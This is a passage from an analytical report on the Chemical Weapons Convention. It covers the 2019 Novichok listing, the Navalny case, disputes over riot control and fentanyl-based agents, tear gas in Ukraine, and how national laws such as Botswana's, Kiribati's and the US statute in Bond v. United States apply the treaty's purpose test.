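OPCW teams collected their own samples after both poisonings, and the agency's laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity. The OPCW called it a toxic chemical in its reports and did not use the word "Novichok", which does not appear in the Annex on Chemicals either.

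Lord Hughes, a former Supreme Court judge, led a public inquiry into Sturgess's death and published his report on 4 December 2025. According to Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* (2025), he concluded that GRU members tried to assassinate Skripal with the same nerve agent that killed Sturgess, that President Vladimir Putin authorised the attempt, and that the attackers recklessly threw away the bottle containing the agent. Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes* adds that this agent was made in Russia and most likely came from the same batch as the one used on the Skripals.

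The UK inquiry concluded that Putin "must have ordered" the attack, according to Holden's *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-Russian spy Skripal, UK inquiry says* (2025). That wording reads like an inference from the circumstances. No criminal court has tested the evidence. Prosecutors have charged three suspected GRU officers, but Russia refuses to extradite them, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025).

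The agent was not on any schedule in 2018, but this did not delay the response. Britain told the Executive Council on 13 March that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either because it had ordered the attack or because it had lost control of its own materials. Britain also accused Russia of failing for many years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. In all, 28 countries expelled 153 Russian diplomats. Russia called the accusations "unfounded" and suggested that Britain use the clarification procedure in Article IX, but Britain chose not to.

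### Twenty months to change a list

Guatemala raised the idea of changing the schedules at a Council meeting on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later, Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a change. Neither step had legal effect, because the Article XV process starts only when a member submits a formal proposal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly propose adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 |
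| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five additions of its own |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal by consensus; Russia dissociates itself but does not block the decision |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes to reject the Russian package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
| 24 September 2019 | The OPCW circulates a modified Russian proposal without the fifth addition |
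| 27 November 2019 | The Conference of the States Parties adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies all members, which starts a 180-day wait |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

Most of these dates come from the Conference's two decisions, reprinted in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), and from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Kelle dates the April objections and describes what happened in the Council.

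The change entered into force 600 days, or about 20 months, after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier.

The first two Russian additions were much narrower versions of the two families in the joint proposal. The third was a single Novichok agent that the joint proposal did not cover. The fourth consisted of carbamates, an unrelated class of chemicals that the United States had studied as possible nerve agents during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The fifth was a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichok agents.

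The OPCW Secretariat found that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Sanders-Zakre (2019) reports in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* that Russia refused to remove the group, according to a Canadian diplomat, and that the Council rejected the whole package. Russia blamed politics, while Canada's ambassador, Sabine Nölke, said Russia wanted to distract attention from the use of Novichok.

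After the objections in April, Russia suggested merging the two proposals. The sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. Russia dropped the fifth group in September, and in November the Conference approved both proposals with a single stroke of the gavel. Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended this outcome shortly before the Conference met, according to the abstract reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019).

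Russia helped put on Schedule 1 an agent that Mirzayanov had attributed to the Soviet programme, while denying that it had ever worked on such agents. This was not an admission, because Mirzayanov's description had been in print for a decade. The two sides accused each other of bad faith throughout but agreed on what to list, apart from one disputed group of chemicals. The Secretariat could assess each addition against written criteria, which helped by giving Russia a technical reason to drop that group.

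### Broad families and narrow entries

The joint proposal and the Russian one differed most in how many chemicals each entry covered. In each family of the joint proposal, four parts of the molecule can vary, and each can be a chain of up to ten carbon atoms. Russia's versions of the same families allowed only one or two carbon atoms in each part and, by Kelle's count, covered just seven chemicals.

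For the joint proposal, Kelle estimates about 300 billion possible molecules. The calculation works as follows:

1. A chain of one to ten carbon atoms can be straight or branched, and there are 879 possible chains.
2. Two of the four variable parts can be any of these chains or a single hydrogen atom. Each of them therefore has 880 options.
3. The other two parts are interchangeable, so swapping their chains gives the same molecule. The number of different pairs is 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760.
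4. Multiplying the options gives 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 299.5 billion.

This total is for one family. The joint proposal contained two families with the same four variable parts, so together they would cover about twice as many molecules. The count also omits the salts of each molecule and chains that form rings. Kelle says that with these included, there is no theoretical limit to the number of molecules.

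Russia objected that some of these molecules might not be very toxic, particularly those with the longest chains, which the sponsors had used as their examples. This is probably true, since chemists have made hardly any of the 300 billion, let alone tested them. But listing a chemical does not in itself make it illegal, and the rules burden only people who want to make or trade it. The Scientific Advisory Board found no commercial source or current use for any of the families it reviewed. Close resemblance to a listed agent is also one of the criteria for Schedule 1.

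Listing these molecules in Schedule 1 would become more burdensome if somebody found a medical use for one of them, because the schedule's limits on quantities and transfers would then apply to a medicine. Members dealt with this problem for saxitoxin by relaxing one rule, and they could do so again.

A broad family can also cover an agent without singling it out, which is an advantage when governments want to keep details secret. Kelle notes that the example chemicals in the joint proposal had not appeared in the open literature on Novichok agents. The proposal did not use that name either, but diplomats said in their speeches that the families were Novichok agents and that one of them included the Salisbury chemical.

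An official who isn't a chemist may be unable to tell whether a substance belongs to a family, and some researchers have tried to solve this problem with software. Kelle points out that some of the chemicals under discussion in 2019 already belonged to a broad family of precursors that had been on Schedule 2 since 1997. They became subject to the stricter Schedule 1 rules when the amendment took effect.

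The final text has four new entries. The Secretariat merged Russia's two narrow families into the broad ones, which became the first two entries. The third names the single agent from Russia's list, and the fourth covers the carbamates.

### The poisoning of Navalny in 2020

The new entries had been in force for 74 days when Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Russia on 20 August 2020. Doctors in the Siberian city of Omsk gave him emergency treatment, and two days later he was in the Charité hospital in Berlin. By 3 September, German experts had concluded that he had been poisoned with a nerve agent from the Novichok group.

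Germany asked the OPCW for help. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020), a team checked Navalny's identity in intensive care on 6 September and watched the hospital's staff take blood and urine. The OPCW kept the samples in its custody until it sent them to two of its approved laboratories, which found traces of a nerve agent similar in structure to chemicals in two of the new entries. According to the summary, the agent "is not listed in the Annex on Chemicals".

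The agent was unlawful even though it was not on the list. Arias, then the Director-General, had said on 3 September that the Convention treats "any poisoning of an individual through the use of a nerve agent" as a use of chemical weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical Arms Watchdog Voices 'Grave Concern' Over Navalny Case* (2020).

The public evidence does not show that the poisoners chose this agent because it was not on the new list. The OPCW classified the details of the chemical and did not state in its summary who made it or when, so the agent could be decades old. A poisoner who intends to deny everything would also gain little from using an unlisted chemical, since the attack is illegal either way.

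The case still suggests that the amendment had not fully dealt with Novichok agents. Governments with access to intelligence on the Soviet programme had just spent two years on the problem, yet somebody had a related agent that their list did not cover. The sponsors may not have known about it, or they may have known and kept quiet for the same reasons as in the 1990s.

### Questions to Russia under Article IX

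On 1 October 2020 Russia asked the OPCW to send experts to work with its own. According to the OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny*, Arias agreed to send a team at short notice if Russia met the usual legal requirements and Navalny consented to the team seeing his Russian medical file and samples.

The two sides never agreed on terms, and the visit did not take place. The Russian Federation (2021) said it had mainly wanted a joint analysis of the samples taken in Omsk, to compare with the OPCW's results. Russia maintained that the Omsk samples showed no nerve agent. A comparison could have been useful, but the OPCW had good reason to insist on the terms it had applied in Germany, because an investigation loses much of its value if the state under suspicion sets the rules.

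A year later 45 states, led by Britain, used the Article IX procedure that Russia had recommended to Britain in 2018. On 5 October 2021 they asked Russia what it had done about the poisoning and why it could not accept the standard terms for a visit. Russia had ten days to reply.

Russia replied in two days. *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021) describes the reply as a package of more than 230 pages, mostly official correspondence that Germany and Russia had already exchanged with the OPCW. Russia's ambassador called it a "worthy and legally calibrated response". Germany said the package did not answer the questions.

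Russia also asked Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the OPCW why they were hiding the agent's formula from Russian experts. Britain answered that Russian doctors had been able to take the same kind of samples from Navalny as those in which five separate laboratories had found a nerve agent. This does not fully answer Russia's complaint, because Russia wanted to see what those laboratories had found. Publishing the formula would have made the evidence easier to check, but it would also have revealed a new agent to potential poisoners.

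Russia sent the OPCW a critique of the replies on 2 November, *Assessment of the Responses of the United Kingdom, Germany, France, and Sweden* (2021). At the end of that month, 55 states repeated the original request at the yearly Conference. They could then have asked for a group of experts, a special session of the Council or a challenge inspection, but Kelle (2022) found that they seemed to have decided against going further.

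Meier and Kelle (2021) concluded that Russia had "shut the door to the least confrontational solution". Kelle also doubts that the stronger tools would have produced more than circumstantial evidence about who poisoned Navalny, and expects that using them would have divided the members further. That may be right, but it makes Article IX look weak, because a state can meet the deadline by sending old letters, and its accusers then have to choose between escalating and giving up. The five European governments that say epibatidine killed Navalny in 2024 started with the same procedure in 2026.

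### What listing changed in practice

According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), states had until 2 October 2020 to declare any laboratory that was already working with the new chemicals when the amendment took effect and planned to continue in 2021. Inspectors would visit a newly declared laboratory as soon as possible.

The 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook of declared chemicals includes 84 from the new Schedule 1 entries, according to NACWC. But the number of declared Schedule 1 facilities hardly changed. The OPCW counted 27 in 23 countries at the end of 2020, and there were 28 at the end of 2024. Most of the work on the new chemicals probably took place in laboratories the agency already knew about, such as those that test detectors and treatments.

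These figures show no sign of a hidden weapons programme, but the new rules were not well suited to finding one. Costanzi and Koblentz note that the rules did not require a member to declare a facility it had dismantled before they took effect. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused Russia over Salisbury, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany. Demolition would free Russia from declaring the site under the new rules, but it would not excuse any failure to declare a past weapons programme, because that duty never depended on the schedules.

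Laboratories also need reference data, which are measurements of known chemicals that they can compare with an unknown sample. The OPCW keeps these data in its Central Analytical Database. After the amendment, the OPCW added data on some of the new Schedule 1 chemicals, as the Scientific Advisory Board had urged.

However, the OPCW can collect data on a chemical before it is listed. In November 2025 the OPCW (2025) published one set of checked data on unscheduled chemicals relevant to the Convention and another on scheduled ones. A note from the OPCW (2026) shows that data on unscheduled chemicals also go into the database that inspectors use on site. So the OPCW can prepare for an unlisted agent if a government or laboratory shares what it knows.

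Listing an agent has more effect on what inspectors may look for. Before June 2020, a state facing a challenge inspection could have kept inspectors from identifying the Salisbury agent by using its right to limit sample analysis, but it can no longer do so.

### Whether to keep extending the lists

Kelle concludes from the Navalny case that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". He still considers the schedules useful for verification, but thinks extending them can only help inspectors catch up with agents already identified. He would rather members reaffirm the purpose test and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states. The negotiators of the 1980s were thinking mainly of war, and Kelle fears that repeated assassinations with toxic chemicals could gradually weaken the whole ban.

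Costanzi and Koblentz want the members to add more chemicals to the schedules. They made this case in April 2020, four months before Navalny's poisoning, and again a year later. They argue that the schedules should cover whole families wherever possible, so that a small change to a listed agent doesn't produce an unlisted one. They also recommend a thorough survey of the nerve agents already described in the literature, and the training and equipment inspectors would need to test for the new entries.

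Costanzi and Koblentz disagree with Kelle only about how much another amendment would achieve. They, too, call the purpose test a fundamental pillar of the treaty, and nothing in Kelle's argument rules out another amendment.

Adding a family of chemicals to the schedules would be worthwhile if governments already know about it and industry does not use it, because the burden would be small and inspectors could then look for it. The sponsors would have to keep the description broad enough not to advertise a particular agent. But a longer list would do little about an undeclared laboratory.

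The process is also slow. The 2019 amendment took 20 months even though no industry had a reason to resist it, and a chemical with commercial uses would probably cause a longer argument. The members had added nothing more to Schedule 1 by 2024, when the OPCW's guide for diplomats listed twelve entries for toxic chemicals, the original eight and the four from 2019.

National rules can take longer still. In May 2026, almost six years after the four entries took effect, Thailand's Ministry of Industry was consulting the public on a draft that would add them to its list of hazardous substances, according to ChemRadar (2026).

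## Disputes over permitted purposes

Members cannot settle the argument over tear gas by extending the schedules, because Article II defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is on no schedule. The limits on tear gas therefore depend mostly on the purpose test, and how much that test forbids depends on the permitted purposes. The most disputed of these is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

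### What the text leaves open

Under the definition published by the OPCW, a riot control agent quickly irritates the senses or disables people physically, and its effects disappear soon after exposure ends. According to the OPCW guide for diplomats, the Scientific Advisory Board reviewed 60 candidates and advised in 2017 that 17 of them fit this definition. One of the 17 is CS, a common tear gas.

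In Article I, members promise not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". Under Article III, they must declare the name of each chemical they hold for riot control, but not the amount.

The Convention defines neither "law enforcement" nor "method of warfare". The word "including" implies that law enforcement goes beyond riot control, but the text does not specify how far. It also does not settle whether a government may enforce its law abroad, or which chemicals police may use. The only clear limit is that police may not use Schedule 1 chemicals.

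### Whether tear gas can be a chemical weapon

In April 1994 the American ambassador Stephen Ledogar told the Senate that the treaty defines riot control agents separately because "they themselves are not considered chemical weapons". On this reading, the treaty's only restriction on these agents is the ban on using them as a method of warfare. The main argument for this reading is that the ban would be redundant if the general purpose criterion already covered tear gas.

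Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and Justin Smith answered Ledogar two months later in their memorandum on riot control agents, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). Their argument runs as follows:

1. The definition of a toxic chemical includes any chemical that can incapacitate people temporarily.
2. Sensory irritation and disabling physical effects incapacitate people temporarily, so every riot control agent is a toxic chemical.
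3. The purpose test applies to all toxic chemicals and exempts no group of them.
4. A riot control agent is therefore a chemical weapon unless it meets the conditions for a permitted purpose.

The two readings differ most over possession. If an army fills a large stock of howitzer shells with tear gas, on Ledogar's reading it breaks no rule until it fires them in war. Chayes and his co-authors would instead check the shells against each permitted purpose. A few might help to train troops in protective gear, but no peaceful activity, police operation or permitted military use requires a stockpile. On their reading, the shells are therefore chemical weapons, which the army must declare and destroy.

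The memorandum traces the separate ban to a dispute over the Geneva Protocol. The United States had long maintained that the Protocol did not cover tear gas, and the negotiators almost certainly repeated the rule to prevent the same argument over the new treaty. Ledogar's reading also creates a redundancy, because if tear gas were outside the purpose test, the negotiators would have had little reason to list riot control as a permitted purpose.

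The second step is the easiest to attack, but it holds even though a mild irritant need not incapacitate anybody. The definition requires only that a chemical *can* do so, and police would have little use for a tear gas that couldn't. The memorandum has the better reading of the text. Ledogar's would let states stockpile tear gas shells that they could use only by breaking the treaty.

### Where policing ends and warfare begins

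Chayes and colleagues also proposed guidelines for the terms the Convention leaves undefined. A state could invoke law enforcement only where international law lets it enforce its own law, which normally means on its own territory or with the consent of the government concerned. United Nations forces would need specific authorisation. An act that amounted to a method of warfare could never count as law enforcement, because otherwise a government fighting a civil war could use gas against rebels and claim to be enforcing the law.

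The guidelines treat any use of a toxic chemical against enemy combatants as a method of warfare, whatever the reason. Use against anyone else counts as a method of warfare only if it is meant to achieve a specific military objective.

The paper applies these rules to a US executive order from the 1970s that let American forces use riot control agents defensively to save lives. The table gives the paper's answers for the order's four examples.

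| Situation | Lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war riot | Yes | Prisoners are no longer combatants, and any military objective is remote |
| An enemy uses civilians to screen an attack | No | Removing the enemy's cover serves a military objective |
| Troops rescue an aircrew in a remote area | Sometimes | The troops may not use the agent on enemy combatants |
| Troops protect a convoy behind the lines | Sometimes | They may use it against rioters, but not against organised forces fighting a war |

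The second answer is the hardest to accept, because soldiers who cannot use tear gas may use bullets. The three scholars, whose proposals were not binding, reply that civilians disabled by gas will struggle to find shelter from gunfire, and that armies could misuse a humanitarian exception.

### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 Chechen gunmen took the audience of Moscow's Dubrovka theatre hostage. Russian special forces released an aerosol into the building and then stormed it. The operation freed hostages, but the chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*.

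Yuri Shevchenko, then Russia's health minister, said a few days later that the gas was based on derivatives of fentanyl, a strong painkiller that doctors also use in anaesthesia. British government chemists later found traces of two fentanyl derivatives on survivors' clothing. These drugs act on the central nervous system, whereas tear gas mainly irritates the eyes, nose and throat.

Russia could argue that the operation was lawful. Its forces had acted on Russian territory to end a serious crime, using chemicals that were not on any schedule. The Convention lists law enforcement as a permitted purpose and does not limit police to riot control agents.

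The 1994 memorandum would have led to a different result. Under its guidelines, a chemical is suitable for law enforcement only if it meets the definition of a riot control agent, except in executions, for which a state could use any chemical not on Schedule 1. Applying them might also have raised the question of whether the gunmen were combatants in the war in Chechnya, in which case any use of a toxic chemical against them would have been unlawful. But the members had not agreed to either rule.

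A government would also have had to seek a finding that Russia had breached the Chemical Weapons Convention, and probably few wanted to accuse it over its response to a mass hostage-taking. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the siege in 2011, but under the right to life, not the Chemical Weapons Convention. It accepted the decision to use gas but faulted Russia for planning the rescue and medical care poorly.

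### The 2021 decision on aerosols

The Scientific Advisory Board advised in 2018 that chemicals acting on the central nervous system do not meet the definition of a riot control agent. It warned that they "can have a very low safety margin when delivered as an aerosol". An aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and police need the chemical to work fast. The amount needed to reliably knock out a gunman may therefore kill a hostage elsewhere in the same hall.

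Australia, Switzerland and the United States started the effort to rule out aerosolized central nervous system-acting chemicals in policing, according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). The Executive Council recommended a decision in March 2021, and the Conference of the States Parties adopted it on 1 December by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it. The decision had 52 co-sponsors, according to OPCW (2021).

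The OPCW's 2021 decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, provides that the aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". A munition designed to harm people by releasing such an aerosol is therefore a chemical weapon. The decision does not address other permitted purposes, such as medicine. Because the decision depends on current science, the members also asked the Board to keep reviewing the subject and report at every review conference.

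Calling the decision an "understanding" allowed it to pass with ten votes against, when a single one would have blocked an amendment to Article II. But the 85 countries that supported it are fewer than half of the convention's members. *Treating People Like Roaches*, a Law in Action blog post, points out that the opponents may not feel bound by the decision, and they include Russia, which used such chemicals in Moscow.

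Russia had opposed the idea before the vote. Its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said in an embassy Facebook post that the proposal did not fit the "subject and purpose" of the Convention, according to TASS. Two days after the vote, Alexander Shulgin, Russia's representative to the OPCW, said the decision ran counter to the treaty and did not specify which chemicals it covered. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other areas. TASS reported that he expected no "political and practical" consequences.

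Shulgin's figure of 10,000 substances is a weak objection, because the decision does not restrict their use in farming or medicine. The decision would affect only a government that wanted to spray one of them at people. The lack of a list is not a defect in itself, since Article II has no list either. Shulgin's objection about definition was stronger, because the decision contains no test for when a chemical acts "primarily" on the central nervous system, and a borderline case would need expert judgment.

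The *Condition 10(C) Report*, a US report on compliance with the Convention, describes the sponsors' effort as partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. The 1994 memorandum had warned of this danger. Several states were already developing new disabling chemicals, and a state did not have to declare one that it held for law enforcement but not for riot control.

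The 2021 decision left that reporting gap open. It added no declaration or inspection requirements, so the OPCW has no routine way to check whether governments follow it.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Dropping tear gas on soldiers in a trench is not plausibly law enforcement, so the dispute over tear gas in Ukraine is mostly about what happened and who did it.

On 1 May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, and of using riot control agents as a method of warfare, according to Reuters' *Ukraine war*. Russia denied the accusation. Chloropicrin was used as a choking agent in the First World War and is now a soil fumigant. Although it irritates the eyes, it is listed on Schedule 3 and so cannot be a riot control agent under the Convention's definition.

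Later that month the OPCW said that the claims it had received from both sides were "insufficiently substantiated" and that neither side had formally asked it to investigate, the Kyiv Independent reported. Ukraine then requested technical assistance, which led to three reports.

The first, OPCW (2024), concerns an incident near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Border guards heard a drone and then something landing in their trench. A soldier found a silver canister with Cyrillic markings and noticed a pungent smell. His eyes watered for about five minutes, and his nose was blocked for about twenty. Ukrainian investigators collected the canister and two soil samples two days later. Two laboratories independently found CS in the canister and in the soil beside it.

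The second report, OPCW (2025), found CS or related compounds in grenades from dugouts at an observation post and a resting position. The third, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), covers an attack near Mariivka on 28 February 2025. The guards there had intercepted the video feed from an approaching drone. Their commander decided to shoot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away, and it came down and caught fire. The laboratories found CS in both grenades that lay by the wreckage.

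Ukraine collected all the samples, so their value as evidence depends on how well the OPCW could check their history. Its teams interviewed witnesses without Ukrainian officials present, verified the dates of photographs and videos, and examined soldiers' messages up the chain of command. They concluded that the samples had remained under proper control, which makes it hard to doubt that the trenches contained CS. The reports do not name a culprit, and the OPCW stressed that the first report did "not seek to identify the source or origin" of the chemical, according to The Moscow Times (2024).

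Russia's mission to the OPCW objected that technical assistance does not include interviewing witnesses or investigating, TASS reported. Russia has since weakened this objection by requesting a visit itself, under the same paragraph of Article VIII, to look into alleged Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals. That visit was still under discussion on 25 November 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). Russia says it regularly sends the OPCW data on such use. In a statement to the Executive Council, Ukraine denied that its forces use the types of gas grenade it accuses Russia of dropping (Ukraine, 2025).

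Russia's denials are also hard to reconcile with what some Russians have shown in public. Britain told the Council in July 2024 that a reporter for the state broadcaster Russia Today had presented video of Russian forces dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. According to the UK Defence Journal, Luke Pollard, the British armed forces minister, has gone further, referring to Russia's "public admission" that it used riot control agents on the battlefield.

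In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russia was stepping up its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine, including chloropicrin. At the time, Reuters reported intelligence findings that Russian troops used riot control agents to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then fired on them in the open (*Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, Reuters via Dunya News, 2026). Tear gas used this way helps to kill people, which undercuts the idea that it is a humane alternative to bullets.

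The evidence for the use of chloropicrin is weaker than the evidence for CS. The OPCW's laboratories tested the samples for scheduled chemicals, including chloropicrin, as well as riot control agents, but the findings the OPCW summarised cover only CS and related compounds. Samples from a few sites cannot rule out the use of chloropicrin elsewhere along a very long front. Outsiders still have to rely largely on statements by governments that support Ukraine.

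Ukraine's count of incidents has risen steadily. It reported 9,905 cases between February 2023 and June 2025. In March 2026 it reported more than 12,500 since the start of the full-scale invasion (Ukraine, 2026), and by November 2026 the count had reached about 14,000. These are reports from the front, and laboratories have confirmed only a handful. Ukraine acknowledged in its 2025 statement that most of the recorded cases involved munitions of unspecified types. The total indicates scale, but it does not establish which chemical Russia used in each case.

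On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published a 79-page investigation that blamed Russian forces for the Illinka attack. It was the first to link the use of CS to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The investigators had found a video of a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops, posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Ukrainian prosecutors then named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect in a series of such attacks, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026).

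Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). The OPCW found that Ukraine's methods, including its handling of digital evidence, met the agency's standards. This finding supports the investigation, but the OPCW has not itself attributed the attack to Russia.

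On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents as weapons and said that the next steps must include identifying the perpetrators through the OPCW (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). The OPCW's mandate to name attackers covers only Syria, so its members would probably have to vote on a new mandate.

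### Whether to narrow the exception

Governments were unlikely to accept a treaty without an exception for law enforcement, because police in many countries use tear gas and their stocks would otherwise be chemical weapons. Those who see no need for further limits can also point out that the type and quantity conditions already apply. A police force with enough tear gas for a military campaign would fail the quantity condition, regardless of its intent.

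Outsiders rarely know the quantity a government holds, because governments do not have to declare it and the OPCW cannot routinely inspect the stocks. The quantity condition also would not have helped much in the worst cases. In Moscow the special forces used an amount meant for one building, and in Illinka the drone dropped a single grenade.

The condition on type has mattered more in these disputes than the condition on quantity. Under it, tear gas in howitzer shells is a chemical weapon even if the owner calls it police equipment. Member states applied the same reasoning in 2021 when they decided that the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. They were right to do so, because if each government could decide for itself what counts as law enforcement, it could exempt almost any disabling chemical from the ban.

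It is reasonable to worry about a majority narrowing the permitted purposes over a minority's objections, because it might next try to restrict an industrial or medical use. The 2021 decision avoids most of this danger by covering only one method of delivery and following published scientific advice. Its main weakness is that the states that caused the concern behind it can ignore it with little risk of discovery.

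Fuller declarations would help more than another understanding. If governments reported every toxic chemical they held for law enforcement, with the amount and the type of munition, other members could compare those stocks with what police plausibly need. Making this compulsory would probably require amending Article III, which a single opponent could block. Governments that want a tighter rule could start by publishing their own figures.

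## How national laws and courts apply the purpose test

The Convention binds governments rather than individuals, so someone who steals chlorine to gas people can face chemical weapons charges only under national law. Article VII therefore requires each member to make the acts banned by the treaty crimes under its own law, including when its citizens commit them abroad.

Governments also have to supervise legitimate users. In its guide *National Implementation Measures*, VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states carry out treaties, derives this duty from Article VI.

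The purpose test works well in criminal law because a court can hear evidence about what a defendant intended. It works less well in licensing, where officials have to tell companies in advance which chemicals need a permit.

### Three national laws

Kiribati uses the purpose test for crimes and the schedules for permits. Its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* repeats the treaty definition almost word for word, so a toxic chemical can be "any chemical" that harms people or animals in the way the treaty describes. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly makes, keeps or uses a chemical weapon faces up to life imprisonment.

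The permit rules are much narrower. People need an official's consent to make, acquire, keep or use a Schedule 1 chemical, and to import or export a chemical on any of the three schedules. The maximum sentence for breaking these rules is one year. Chlorine is not on any schedule, so an importer needs no consent for it under the Act, but commits the far more serious offence if the chlorine is meant for gassing people.

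The United States also copied the full definition, in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. OpenJurist's *22 U.S.C. § 6701*, a reprint of the Act's definitions, shows a few changes, such as naming capital punishment as a law enforcement purpose. The criminal ban, in section 229 of the federal criminal code, applies to any person who knowingly develops, possesses or uses a chemical weapon, or threatens to use one, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chemical Weapons* (2011). Article I of the Convention does not mention threats.

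Congress also copied the three schedules into the Act. That copy lacks the four entries added in 2019, but the criminal ban still covers Novichok agents because the American definition of a toxic chemical, like Kiribati's, begins with "any chemical".

Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* Act, in force since June 2018, has a similar formula but defines a toxic chemical as "any scheduled chemical" that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Chlorine is not a scheduled chemical, so a person who gassed a crowd with it would not have used a chemical weapon under the Act. Prosecutors could still bring charges such as murder, but they would have trouble charging somebody who had only stored the gas for an attack.

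Tear gas is on no schedule, so it cannot be a toxic chemical under the definition in Botswana's Act. The Act separately bans using riot control agents as a method of warfare, but not stockpiling them for that purpose. Ledogar read the Convention in much the same way.

Another section may restore the full purpose test by giving the Convention, including any amendments, "force of law in Botswana". A prosecutor could argue that Article II therefore applies directly. The defence could reply that nobody should go to prison under a broader definition than the one in the criminal statute. The drafters could have avoided this uncertainty by writing "any chemical" instead of "any scheduled chemical".

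### How many members have complete laws

By 31 July 2025, 166 of the Convention's 193 members had reported some implementing legislation, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). In 130 of them, the legislation covered all the "initial measures", which are the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. These measures include the treaty definitions, criminal penalties, and controls on chemicals. The other 36 had covered some of them. Of the 27 members that had no legislation or had not reported any, 25 had told the OPCW about a draft.

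The number of members reporting each measure has grown since 2013, especially for the definitions on which the purpose test depends:

| Measure in national law | Members in 2013 | Members in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full definition of a chemical weapon | 123 | 148 |
| Full definition of a toxic chemical | 94 | 143 |
| Full definition of the permitted purposes | 96 | 139 |
| Reporting of Schedule 1 transfers | 103 | 136 |
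| Criminal law that applies to citizens abroad | 122 | 132 |

These figures come from the members themselves. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the agency generally left the other members' entries unchanged. It can check some of the answers because 159 members have sent it the text of at least some of their measures. But the totals cover only what the laws contain, and a country can have a complete statute but no officials trained to enforce it.

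Members have been slower to adopt the 2019 additions to Schedule 1. Five years after the additions took effect, the OPCW knew of only 82 members whose national law covered them, either through an amendment or automatically. They included 21 of the 29 members in the Western group but only 13 of the 52 in Africa. Some other members may have adopted the additions without telling the OPCW.

The effect of the delay depends on how each country wrote its law. Kiribati's Act refers to the Convention as amended, so it covers new entries as soon as they bind the country. If a country prints its own lists but copies the full definition, a delay affects permits and declarations but not the criminal ban. Under a definition like Botswana's, a new agent also falls outside the Act's ban until the government updates the list.

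### *Bond v. United States*

*Bond v. United States*, the leading court case on the breadth of the purpose test, began when Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant. Bond repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, front door knob and car door handles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States* reports that the woman suffered only a minor burn, which she treated with water.

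Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon under section 229. Bond pleaded guilty but kept the right to challenge the law, and received a six-year sentence, according to LexPlug's *Bond v. United States*. An appeals court first held that she had no right to bring the challenge, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2011. The appeals court then considered her argument and rejected it.

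Her challenge concerned the division of power between the federal government and the states, which prosecute most ordinary crime. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to carry out a treaty through a law it might otherwise have had no power to pass. Bond argued that the ruling did not let Congress take over the prosecution of a local assault. One appeals judge ruled against her but complained of the statute's "shockingly broad definitions" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2013).

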